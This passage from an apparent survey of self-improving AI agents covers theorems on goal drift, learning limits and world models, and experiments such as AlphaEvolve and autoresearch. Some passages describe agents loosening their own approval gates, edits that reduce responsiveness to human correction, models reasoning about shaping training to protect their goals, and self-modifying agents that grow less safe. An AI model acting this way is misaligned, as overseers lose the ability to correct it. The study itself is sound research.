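For example, suppose an agent earns 1 point for each step it works and nothing for each step it idles. With γ at 0.99, it can earn at most 100 discounted points. If ε is 1, it could work for 459 steps and then turn itself into an agent that idles forever. This plan loses 0.99 points when measured from the start, which is within the tolerance, but all 100 when measured from step 460. Making the agent ten times more accurate, with an ε of 0.1, delays the switch to idling by only 229 steps.

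Tětek and colleagues found no such decay in agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong information about their goal, their surroundings or the right discount rate. Such an agent never selects a successor that it expects to do worse, so it keeps its original errors but self-modification adds no new ones. For example, if its utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 at each step, it loses at most 2 points out of 100, however long it runs.

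A constant loss can still be large. In another of their examples, an agent collects a point at every step until a disaster occurs, and nothing after that. One action is safe and the other has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, but the agent believes that both have a 1% chance. It sees no difference between them, so it may take the risky action every time. When γ is 0.99, it then loses about two-thirds of the utility it could have had.

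In this model, knowing how unreliable it is wouldn't necessarily protect the imperfect optimiser, because it would have to reason about its unreliability with the same unreliable methods. Tětek and colleagues leave open whether an agent that could reason more precisely about its limits would be more reluctant to modify itself. They also left out people who could step in and correct the agent. Their bound describes the worst case, and they don't claim that every imperfect agent would deteriorate this way. The bound matters most when designers care about the distant future but give the agent a discount rate for convenience, because the agent then almost ignores distant disasters.

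### Changes that undermine learning

An agent could keep its goal and still lose the ability to learn how to achieve it. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, studied agents that modify themselves on the basis of limited data. They divide what an agent can change into five parts:

- the algorithm, meaning the rules by which it updates itself from data
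- the representation, which determines what predictors it can express
- the architecture, or how information flows between its components
- the substrate, meaning the kind of computer and memory it runs on
- the metacognitive part, which decides what changes to consider and approve

For each part, they consider the set of predictors the agent could eventually reach through its changes. They measure the set's capacity by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples for which the set can match every possible pattern of yes-or-no labels. Predictors based on a polynomial of degree 9 can match any labels on ten points along a line, even labels chosen by coin toss, so the agent learns nothing about the next example from a perfect score on those ten.

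Now suppose that an agent raises the degree of the polynomial it fits by one whenever this increases its utility, perhaps because the new curve fits its data better. Without a cap, its capacity can grow forever, even though each change looks like an improvement. Wang and colleagues proved that a guarantee of learning from a finite number of examples, whatever the source of the data, still holds if and only if the set of all predictors the agent can reach has a finite VC dimension. Limiting capacity at each stage isn't enough, because an agent that considers one predictor at a time has a VC dimension of zero at every stage but may eventually be able to reach every predictor.

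Their remedy, the Two-Gate rule, accepts a change only if it passes two checks. First, the new version must beat the old one on separate validation data by at least 2s + τ, where τ is a chosen margin. Sampling error could shift each version's score by s, so a gap of 2s might be luck. Second, everything the new version can express must lie within a set whose VC dimension is at most K, and this set must have been fixed before anyone looked at the validation data. With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the true error rate by at least τ. If the agent starts 20 percentage points above the lowest error rate possible within that set and τ is 1 point, it can then accept at most 20 changes.

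The sampling error is roughly √((K + log(1/δ))/n), where K measures capacity, n is the number of validation examples and δ is the accepted chance that the estimate fails. Leaving aside a constant factor, a K of 10, a δ of 0.05 and 10,000 examples give a sampling error of about 3.6 percentage points. A change must improve the score by twice that, 7.2 points, plus the margin. If K is 1,000, the requirement rises above 63 points, so the rule would reject many real improvements in a high-capacity system.

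Neither gate requires the agent to explain why a change works or to know what kind of system it is, and an engineer could apply both from outside. But someone must know a valid upper limit on what the system could become, and that knowledge would count as a very narrow self-model if the system held it. Wang and colleagues say that finding usable limits for agents that change several parts at once is still an open problem.

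The agent must also be unable to weaken the gates. If it can edit its approval procedure, it may find a loose gate useful because more changes would pass. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gates unchangeable, enforcing them from outside the agent, or requiring every edit to a gate to preserve the capacity limit, but they don't claim to have solved the problem of securing whatever protects the gates. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies their framework to human oversight. An agent could keep its short-term performance high while its edits made it less responsive to later correction, so people might keep giving feedback that had less and less effect.

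### From utility functions to trained networks

The learning theorem applies only loosely to neural networks. Modern networks often have enormous capacity and still do well on new data, partly because of how people train them and partly because real data has structure. Wang and colleagues accept this. An agent that exceeds the capacity limit loses a guarantee that covers every possible source of data, but it may still learn successfully from the data it encounters. The proofs also assume independent examples from a source that never changes, whereas an agent that rewrites its own tools may change what data it collects.

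The theorems about goals depend on the stronger assumption that the agent has a utility function and consults it before changing itself. No one can find such a function by inspecting a language model's weights. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to develop one because inconsistent preferences are wasteful. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could spend all its money travelling in circles. He thought a system that examined its own structure would remove as many of these weaknesses as its resources allowed, and would end up acting as if it maximised a utility function.

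However, acting as if one has a utility function is a very weak condition. Everitt and colleagues observe that, without self-modification, any policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that assigns maximum utility whenever the agent follows that policy. If the goal were defined this way, any change in behaviour would change it, so an agent that preserved its goal could never improve. The theorems are informative about a trained network only if the network has goals narrower than its whole pattern of behaviour and uses them to judge changes to itself.

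Training with rewards adjusts a network's weights from outside, and the resulting network need not calculate future reward or pursue it. In ordinary training, the network doesn't choose its next version, but its behaviour can influence what the training reinforces, and some language models have reasoned about using this influence to protect their goals. When an agent works inside a loop with a fixed outside test, which changes survive may depend more on the test than on any goals the agent has.

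Agents can also change for the worse without apparently intending to. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao et al., 2026) studied language-model agents that modify themselves as they work, including some built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's strongest models in 2025. Some became less safe as they accumulated memories, and some introduced security flaws when they created and reused tools. These changes look more like the ignorant agent's accidents than the hedonistic agent's deliberate change of goal. If they are accidents, agents that could predict how a new memory would affect their later behaviour should drift less, provided they also cared about the difference.

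## Theorems on whether skilled action requires a model

Everitt and colleagues assumed that their realistic agent could predict how a change would affect it. Other theorists try to prove that an agent needs a model to act skilfully. If such a proof covered an agent's knowledge of itself, it would show that a competent self-improver needs a self-model, however it is built. The existing theorems mostly concern models of an agent's surroundings, so extending them to self-models requires a further argument.

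### The good regulator theorem

The best-known result of this kind comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator that responds to a system's state and, together with the system, produces an outcome. In one example, the regulator is an airport control tower, and the system's state includes each aircraft's position and remaining fuel. The regulator succeeds if it makes the outcome's entropy, or average unpredictability, as low as possible.

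Suppose that in one state of the system, the regulator sometimes takes an action that produces outcome A and sometimes one that produces outcome B. If A is the more common outcome overall, the regulator isn't optimal, because it could make outcomes more predictable by always producing A in that state. An optimal regulator can still switch between actions that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby regard this as unnecessary complexity. Without it, the regulator takes exactly one action in each state. They call such a regulator a model of the system because its actions are a fixed function of the system's states.

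This result is much weaker than the title suggests. A thermostat that heats a cold room and cools a warm one would count as a model of the room, even if it could not predict the temperature an hour from now. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, credit John Baez and John Wentworth with pointing out that the theorem covers only good regulators without unnecessary complexity. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, add that the mapping can assign the same action to every state, so a device that always does the same thing could qualify as a model. A predictable outcome also need not be a good one, since a heater stuck on full power might predictably keep a room at 40 degrees.

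Virgo and colleagues defend a different version, in which a model is something an observer attributes to an agent. Their agent has an internal state that determines its next action and changes with each sensor reading. It is a good regulator if, from some set of starting conditions, the agent and its environment always remain in states that count as good. For example, a thermostat might turn the heating off when a room warms to 24 degrees and on again when it cools to 20, in a room whose temperature moves one degree a minute. An observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is between 20 and 23 degrees, and "off" as the belief that it is between 21 and 24. Virgo and colleagues prove that every good regulator can be interpreted this way, with beliefs that change consistently as new sensor readings arrive.

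The theorem also applies to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so the observer can attribute only one unchanging belief to it. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. Because the theorem covers both, it can't be used to determine how much a skilled agent must know. It also doesn't establish that a skilled agent needs a model of itself. The theorem covers agents that regulate themselves, such as an organism that controls its own temperature, but the model the observer attributes to the organism is a model of the organism's environment.

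### Reading a model out of an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion by requiring more of the agent. It has to achieve many different goals, including some that take many steps. Its environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current state. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* with a probability P that never changes. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other.

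The simplest goals are to reach one of a set of states, either immediately or eventually. A goal of depth n is a sequence of up to n of these simple goals, or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might succeed either by completing a repair step by step or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault. The failure rate δ is measured relative to the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1 and the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, this agent achieves it at least 72% of the time.

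Suppose that an agent meets this standard for all goals up to depth n, where n is more than 1. Richens and colleagues prove that an outsider who can give it goals and watch its choices can estimate every P with an error of at most

√(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)))

When P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 if n is 51 and about 0.053 if n is 201. Even a poor agent must contain an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. With a δ of 0.9, an agent might achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate, but the error is still at most about 0.105 when n is 451.

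The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens with probability P. Before pushing the door ten times, the robot must use its first action to bet on whether the door will open at most r times or more than r times. It succeeds if the bet is right. We repeat the offer with different values of r. If a perfect robot chooses "more than 2" when r is 2 but "at most 3" when r is 3, then P must be between about 26% and 36%. More pushes would narrow the range, while a less reliable robot would widen it. To choose this well, the robot must have information about P in some form, even though we never asked it for a probability.

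The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains this information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. The policy may also contain little information about rare events. If an event's probability P is 0.001, δ is 0.1 and n is 201, the bound allows an error of about 0.003, which is larger than P, so the policy need not reflect that the event can happen at all.

Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of their method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random movement, and longer records produced more capable agents. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem provided no useful guarantee for any of them. The method still recovered fairly accurate models, and the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of the goals the agents could handle.

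Richens and colleagues prove in a second theorem that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes needs no such model. An agent choosing between two levers, with the sole goal that the lever works at the next step, only needs to know which lever is better. It would make the same choice whether the levers worked 90% and 80% of the time or 2% and 1%, so the probabilities could not be recovered from its choices, even if those choices were always correct. For goals that take several steps, the actual probabilities matter. One step that works 50% of the time is slightly worse than a sequence of three steps that each work 80% of the time, because the whole sequence succeeds about 51% of the time. An agent that knew only that the single step was less likely to work than each of the others could not make this comparison.

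### Randomness, hidden states and average performance

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the first theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random, as long as their failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between the two sides of each bet would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, but nothing could be learned from its choices. Cifuentes also showed that simpler goals are enough, such as a choice between one success and several failures in a row. With these goals, the error for agents that don't randomise shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, faster than in the original theorem.

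The extension also covers agents that see only part of the environment's state, and even agents to which every state looks the same. This is possible because the goals in the proof have no time limit, so the agent can move at random until it has made enough attempts. Only its first choice, between the two sides of the bet, requires knowledge of the probabilities, and it could win without ever finding out that it had won. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals concern what the agent observes instead of the real state of the environment. The result might also fail if the goals had a time limit.

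In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) assumes only that an agent performs well on average over a set of tasks in which it bets on whether an event will follow a series of actions. Suppose the better side of every bet wins 75% of the time, and the agent's average success rate is at least 98% of the best possible. The agent then chooses the worse side at most 3% of the time, so it must have information that separates the situations where the event is likely from those where it isn't. Nayebi proves a similar result about memory. Two situations can look identical but call for opposite bets, for instance because the agent locked a door behind it in one of them. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish them will lose more often than it should.

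These bets require the agent to know whether a probability is above or below 50%, but not its value. Nayebi shows that a perfect agent can place the same bets in two environments with different probabilities. To recover the values, an observer has to make the agent compare the event with lotteries that have various known chances of winning. What an agent must represent therefore depends on its tasks, and Nayebi stresses that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

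### Whether the model must include the agent

None of these papers proves that a competent agent must model itself, so extending their results from models of the world to models of the agent is an inference. For example, if a language model can edit its own harness, we can treat the harness as part of the model's environment, with the code as part of the state and each edit as an action. One goal might be to reach a version that passes a set of tests and then use it to build a better one. If the language model were good at a wide range of such goals, the theorem of Richens and colleagues would imply that its choices encode fairly accurate probabilities for the results of each edit, which would amount to a self-model. If the language model could also launch a copy of itself in the new harness, those probabilities would have to reflect how the copy behaves.

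This argument depends on where we draw the line between the agent and its environment. If we count the harness as part of the agent, the theorem implies only a model of the world outside, much as with Virgo and colleagues' organism. If we count it as part of the environment, the theorem covers the harness and any copies, but not directly the weights that determine the edits.

Self-modification also fits the theorem's assumptions poorly. The theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, but an agent may be unable to undo an edit that stops it from running code. Training changes the weights and therefore the policy, so there is no longer one fixed agent whose choices we can compare. The proof also uses goals in which the agent keeps returning to the same state and repeating the same action, as the robot does with the door. A self-improving system has little reason to keep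 returning to an old version of its code and trying the same edit. Conant and Ashby allowed for systems that change slowly, and said that their regulators would need models that change too, but a single edit can change a program drastically and all at once.

An agent this competent may also not be possible. Richens and colleagues point out that if learning a model of some domain isn't feasible, no agent can be sure of doing well at long goals there. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for predicting what edited code will do, so an agent that had to handle every possible edit would probably face this problem. A real system could avoid it by making only edits whose effects it can predict or test.

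Testing matters because the agents in the theorem have to commit before they see any results. The robot places its bet before it pushes the door. A program that tries an edit in a sandbox, reads the score and undoes the edit if the score falls doesn't need to predict the result. It might improve steadily even if it did badly at the bets in the proof, and the theorem wouldn't apply to it if it did badly at them.

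Conant and Ashby illustrated a similar difference with a cow. When the cow's blood cools, its brain makes the body generate more heat. Its nervous system can also respond to cold air on the skin, before the blood cools at all. They considered reacting to blood temperature the inferior method because it always lets some error through. In a loop that tests edits in a sandbox, the error is a bad edit that the program discards, which does little harm unless trials take a lot of resources or the damage is permanent.

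A loop that judges one change at a time also resembles the case of the two levers. It only has to find an edit that scores better now, and it could choose perfectly without knowing how likely each edit is to work. But suppose an agent is planning several versions ahead and considers rewriting its memory code in a way that will lower its score at first but make three later improvements possible. To judge whether this is worthwhile before trying it, the agent would need to estimate how likely each later step is to succeed. If this reasoning is right, the need for a self-model grows with the number of changes an agent plans ahead and with how much it loses when a trial fails.

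Even then, the self-model might be narrow. An agent whose goals all concern coding scores would need to know how its edits to itself affect its coding, but not whether they make it less honest. It could also overlook an edit that makes it delete a user's files once in a thousand runs, because the theorem requires little knowledge of rare events.

### Formal agents that predict themselves

Some theoretical agents have self-models. Most of them descend from AIXI, an idealised agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, gives simpler ones more weight, and searches through all possible plans before each action. No real computer could run it. AIXI itself doesn't need to learn how it tends to behave, because it works out the best plan again each time.

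Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replaced most of this planning with self-prediction. Their agent, Self-AIXI, considers many policies it might be following and updates their probabilities as it observes its own actions. Suppose it starts with only two policies, both equally likely, one that goes left 90% of the time and one that does so 50% of the time. After going left three times in a row, it assigns a probability of about 85% to the first policy and about 84% to going left again.

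For each possible action, Self-AIXI estimates how well it would do if it took that action and then behaved as it predicts it will. It takes the action with the highest estimate, which is at least as good as what it expected to do. It then uses that action as evidence when it next predicts its own behavior, so small improvements accumulate. A planner choosing among five actions at each of ten steps would have to compare nearly ten million sequences. Self-AIXI would compare only the five actions, although it would still have to estimate the value of each.

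Catt and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's. They also tested practical approximations of both agents in five environments. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three and equally well in the other two. Self-prediction therefore looks like a way to save computation, and ideal performance doesn't depend on it, since AIXI doesn't use it. Like the Gödel machine, Self-AIXI doesn't need introspective access, because an observer with the same starting assumptions and records could make the same predictions.

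One of the assumptions is that the policies Self-AIXI considers include its own. This is hard to satisfy because an agent that reasons about a whole class of policies can easily be too complex to belong to that class. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, point out that Catt and colleagues had not constructed a suitable class, and construct one using a reflective oracle. This is a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the device. A program could do the opposite of whatever the oracle predicts, as in the proof of Rice's theorem, so the oracle answers some questions at random. A computer can approximate some of these oracles more and more closely, but it can't calculate how close its approximation is. Wyeth and colleagues add that nobody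 has shown that another of the technical assumptions holds for any class of policies and environments.

Besides saving computation, self-prediction can change what an agent chooses when the world contains similar agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that predict their observations and their own actions together, as parts of one "universe". For such an agent, its own choice is evidence about what similar agents will do. The clearest example is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. An agent that treats its copy's choice as independent of its own will always expect to do better by defecting. If it instead expects the copy to match its choice with probability q, cooperating has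 an expected score of 3q points and defecting has an expected score of 5 − 4q, so it cooperates whenever q is above 5/7, or about 71%.

Causal decision theorists reject this reasoning because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. But predicting a copy is useful even if they are right. For example, when several instances of one language model work on the same project, an instance that can identify its own tendency to misread long error logs can use this to predict that the others will probably make the same mistake.

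The theorem of Richens and colleagues assumes that the rules of the environment stay fixed, but this framework doesn't. A "universe" here includes the rules by which the agent learns and changes. Meulemans and colleagues rely on the result that an agent's predictions become accurate, even while it is changing, if the true universe is among those it considers possible. Such an agent could, in principle, learn to predict a system that keeps rewriting itself, including when that system is the agent. However, to satisfy the condition for a class that includes every computable universe, Meulemans and colleagues also need reflective oracles, so real systems could only approximate their most general agent.

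## Experiments on search that knows nothing about the searcher

For years, researchers have run searches that test changes instead of predicting their effects. These experiments show how far such a search can get without a self-model and what kind of knowledge makes it more efficient.

### Evolving learning algorithms from nothing

Researchers had automated parts of machine learning long before language models could write useful code. One popular problem was neural architecture search, in which a program looks for a good arrangement of a neural network's layers and connections. By 2019 there were many elaborate methods for this, and one of the leading ones, ENAS, trained a second network to propose architectures. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) instead picked architectures at random and abandoned the weak ones early in training.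 On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled images, this produced a network with an error rate of 2.85%, compared with the 2.89% published for ENAS. The two methods also performed almost equally well on a language benchmark. A newer method, DARTS, still beat this kind of random search, but by much less than earlier comparisons had suggested.

Random search did so well because people had built the set of possible architectures from parts that experts knew to be useful, so a random choice was often a good one. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, removed most of this help. Their search had to write a complete learning algorithm from 65 basic operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, such as adding two numbers or multiplying a vector by a matrix. The operations did not include derivatives or any concept from machine learning.

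Each candidate program has one part that sets up its memory, one that makes a prediction about an example, and one that adjusts the memory after seeing the right answer. All the programs start out empty. The search then repeats a simple cycle:

1. It deletes the oldest program in the population.
2. It picks a few programs at random, usually ten, and copies the one with the best score.
3. It usually makes a random change to the copy, such as inserting an instruction, removing one or changing one of its inputs.
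4. It scores the new program on small learning tasks and adds it to the population.

In the largest experiments, 10,000 processes ran this cycle for five days. Real and colleagues report that each process went through 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second. Even at the lower speed, the search would have covered more than eight trillion programs.

The best evolved program distinguished pairs of CIFAR-10 categories with 84.06% accuracy, compared with 82.22% for a two-layer neural network designed by hand and 77.65% for a simpler linear method. It also used several techniques that people had already developed, including adding noise to its inputs and combining its weights from different stages of training. In another experiment, the search started from a working network that had to learn quickly, from a few passes through the data. It evolved learning-rate decay, which makes large adjustments at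 first and smaller ones later, in all 30 runs, but in only 3 of 30 when there was plenty of time to learn. The search fitted its solution to the problem even though it contained no explanation of why the solution worked.

Selection was essential to this. Even for fitting a straight-line relationship, only about one random program in ten million beat a standard method. On more complicated data, random search found nothing, while evolution could keep partial successes and build on them.

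This search had no self-model, and its mutation rules contained no knowledge about learning. Earlier work had tried to evolve programs that improve themselves, but Real and colleagues write that they "dropped the self-reflexivity requirement". The evolved programs never replaced the procedure that was evolving them. The experiment therefore shows that blind search can improve learning algorithms, but does not show that it can improve itself. The results were also well behind the field in 2020, partly because the search could not express some techniques that the best networks used.

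### Language models as proposers

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system of the same name that keeps the evolutionary loop but has Gemini, Google's family of language models, write the changes. A person first provides a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate. The starting program is typically a naive solution. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes what happens next:

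1. The system takes existing programs from its database and combines them with prompts.
2. The language models write modifications to the code.
3. The system compiles the modified programs, and the evaluator scores them.
4. Only the highest-ranking programs that work correctly go back into the database. The ranking also rewards variety, for example in the length of the programs, so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too early.

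*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the evaluator to fitness in natural selection. A good evaluator can be hard to design. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Much of the knowledge the search relies on therefore comes from the people who set it up.

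AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous method. It also sped up a kernel used to train Gemini by 23%, as Phil Schmid's blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement* recounts. A kernel is a low-level routine that runs on the chip, so training as a whole speeds up by less. If the kernel took a tenth of the training time, training would get about 2% faster. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the company had deployed algorithms optimised this way across critical parts of its infrastructure.

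In the kernel result, Gemini helped make the training of later Gemini models cheaper. But as with Claude's speed-ups of training code, the task required knowledge of the code rather than self-knowledge. The same edit would have been just as good if the kernel had been used to train a competitor's model.

In 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy introduced a simpler loop called autoresearch. An agent edits the script that trains a small language model, then runs it for five minutes. It keeps the edit only if the model's error on text kept out of training has fallen, and otherwise undoes it. According to Schmid, Karpathy's agent ran about 700 of these experiments and found about 20 changes that also worked in a larger training run. Together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*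 gives the same totals and adds that the improvements held up on a model twice as deep. At five minutes each, 700 experiments take about 58 hours on one GPU, a chip used to train neural networks.

In both searches, a language model's general knowledge of programs and experiments makes its proposals far better than random mutations. The model can write a linear regression on the first try, whereas random search needed about ten million tries. The agent in autoresearch can also learn from its earlier experiments, but their results are about the training script and the small model, not the agent itself. The agent could make equally good proposals even if it believed it was a human engineer.

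### What a failed test costs

Suppose that a fraction p of proposals are improvements and each test costs c. On average, it takes 1/p tests to find one improvement, so

average cost of an accepted change = c/p

In autoresearch, p was about 20/700, or one in 35, and c was five minutes, so each accepted change took an average of just under three hours of computing. Blind search can work with a much smaller p if each test is fast enough. At 2,000 programs a second, AutoML-Zero's search could test ten million programs on one processor in under an hour and a half. At five minutes a test, the same number would take about 95 years.

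The formula also shows that better prediction is worth more when each test is expensive. Raising p from one in 35 to one in 10 saves 25 tests for each accepted change. In autoresearch, 25 tests take about two hours on one GPU, but if each test were a training run costing $100,000, the saving would be $2.5 million.

A search can get a similar benefit by predicting which proposals to test. If 30 of 1,000 proposals are useful, a predictor that lets through 80% of the useful ones and 20% of the others leaves 24 useful proposals and 194 useless ones. Testing these 218 proposals takes about 9 tests per improvement, compared with 33 without the predictor. The search also makes about 42 predictions per improvement, so the filter is worthwhile only if a prediction uses less than about 58% of the resources that a test uses. In practice, a prediction often uses far less.

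This arithmetic treats p as fixed, but p usually falls as a search uses up the easy improvements. It also assumes that the tests are accurate. If a useless change had a 5% chance of scoring well by luck, the 680 or so useless proposals in autoresearch would have produced about 34 false improvements, more than the 20 real ones. Rechecking the changes on a larger model is therefore very important.

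Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, measured how many tokens agents use on verification when they update their own notes, skills or harness between tasks while their weights stay fixed. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and they largely determine what it costs to run. The "RSI Tax" is the number of tokens an agent uses to find and verify updates. Verification accounted for 74.8%, 78.1% and 93.6% of this tax for three methods called Meta-Harness, EvoSkill and RRSI. It accounted for roughly half to three-fifths of all the tokens the agents used, including those used on the tasks themselves. In one setting, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest versions it already had and 182 million to do its 89 tasks.

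Zhang and colleagues compared these methods with an agent that keeps a short note. After every four tasks, the agent looks at any recent failures and revises the note, without testing whether the new version helps. In each of the four combinations of two task sets and two language models, the agent with the note was at least as accurate as all three elaborate methods, and on average it used 66% to 71% fewer tokens. The differences in accuracy were often tiny. In one setting, the difference between 78.7% and 77.5% was a single task. The result is good evidence that the elaborate methods use too many tokens in these settings, but weak evidence that notes produce a better agent.

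The note-taker can work without testing its notes partly because a bad one can be replaced four tasks later. It still relies on external evaluation, since an outside check determines which tasks it has failed. The experiment doesn't show why the notes helped. A note might record how a particular code project is organised, which is knowledge about the task, or that the agent tends to stop before running the final tests, which would be part of a self-model.

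### Learning from outside the loop

A loop can get by with fewer tests, but it still needs outside information. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) showed this in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* with a program that had to work out 48 hidden rules. Each rule generated a sequence of zeros and ones, for example by repeating a pattern. The program saw the first eight digits and added one more in each of 14 rounds.

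Zenil and colleagues compared three sources for the new digits. In closed self-training, the program used whatever its current best guess at the rule predicted. In random verification, it received the true digit at a randomly chosen position. In guided querying, it chose the position where its leading candidate rules disagreed most, and then received the true digit. They measured how well the program could predict later digits, where tossing a coin would score about 0.5:

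| Source of new digits | Final accuracy | Rules found exactly | Average rounds to find the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed self-training | 0.538 | 2.1% | 14.7 |
| Random verification | 0.990 | 87.5% | 7.3 |
| Guided querying | 1.000 | 100% | 5.0 |

(The averages count a rule that the program never found as 15 rounds.)

Accuracy barely changed with closed self-training. Yet in all three conditions, the program's chosen rule agreed with every digit it had accepted, so checking the program's consistency with itself could not have revealed the failure.

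The design almost guaranteed that closed self-training would fail, because a program that trains on its own guesses learns nothing new about the hidden rule. The experiment also used short sequences and a source of answers that never made mistakes, so the numbers wouldn't carry over to language models. Comparing the two successful methods is more informative. Both received true digits, but guided querying needed about 30% fewer rounds than the other method.

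Like Lu's learner, the program gains nothing from a question whose answer it could already work out, so it does better to ask about a position where its candidate rules disagree. To find one, it has to compare the rules, but it doesn't need information about how it came up with them.

### Choosing and predicting experiments

Human researchers face a similar choice when they decide what to try next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well language models make this choice on eight AI research tasks, including selecting training data and training language models. The model being tested described experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate model, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code, so a model could not do well merely by being a better programmer. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one GPU.

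Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions as the models, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), where twice as efficient means reaching the same score in half the computing time. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months.

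The tasks had quick and reliable scores, which many research problems lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The models were also worse than the experts at deciding whether a result meant anything. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. In a loop that keeps every change with a better score, so little repetition would let in lucky results like those described above.

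None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of the human submissions. Most of the better submissions combined or adapted known methods. This suggests that a searcher can make substantial progress with general knowledge of its field, at least on problems of this size.

Choosing experiments well depends partly on predicting their results, since there is little point in running one whose result is already clear. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and earlier results from the same runs. The simplest method is to guess that the next score will equal the last one. The best models closed about half the gap between this method's error and the lowest error that random variation allows.

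Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLE-World*, trained a small language model specifically to predict what a machine-learning program would print if run, including any error message and the final score. The model makes its prediction from the program's code and a description of its data. Its training data were records of about 500,000 programs that agents had written and run. On 1,700 new programs, its predictions matched the real output 77.9% of the time. Predictions from the best of the much larger general-purpose models they tried were right 41.1% of the time.

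These programs were new, but they addressed the same 17 tasks as the training records. On three unfamiliar tasks, MLE-World's accuracy fell to 53.3%, while the best general-purpose model reached 42.1%. MLE-World was least accurate at predicting which programs would run out of time, and those programs also waste the most computing.

Ko and colleagues then gave MLE-World's predictions to an agent that was searching for better programs. The agent could compare four candidates at each step and run only the most promising one. It placed in the 45th percentile of human competitors on average without MLE-World, and between the 47th and 52nd with it, depending on how it used the predictions. In another version, the agent ran the chosen program only if MLE-World predicted a new best score or its prediction was uncertain. This saved 30% to 40% of the remaining running time, with little or no loss of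 performance. The agent still had to run its best programs before submitting one.

The useful information in guided querying, TasteVal and MLE-World was about the task: which rules fit the digits, which experiments are informative and which programs crash. None of these systems needed information about what it was, how it worked or what would happen if someone changed it. An outside system with the same task information could have guided each search equally well.

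MLE-World's confidence score is a partial exception. The score is the probability that MLE-World assigns to its top prediction, such as that a program will finish without an error. The score describes the program, but the search also uses it to estimate whether the prediction is correct, which makes it a narrow form of self-assessment. Ko and colleagues compared this search with a version that skipped runs at random. The two produced programs of similar quality, but the search that used the confidence score needed 19% less running time.

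## Experiments on agents that rewrite their own code

An agent that can edit its own harness learns about itself when it learns about that code, so it has information it could use to build a self-model. It is less clear how much of a self-model these agents use, and whether it matters that the code is their own. In all the experiments below, the language model's weights stay frozen, and test scores help determine which version of the code the loop edits next.

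### Two forerunners

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) started with a short program called an improver. It takes a solution to a problem, prompts a language model for several better versions, scores them and returns the best one. Because the improver is also code, they ran it on itself. They scored each new improver by how good its solutions were on the task of working out a hidden rule about strings of ten binary digits from examples, some of which were mislabeled.

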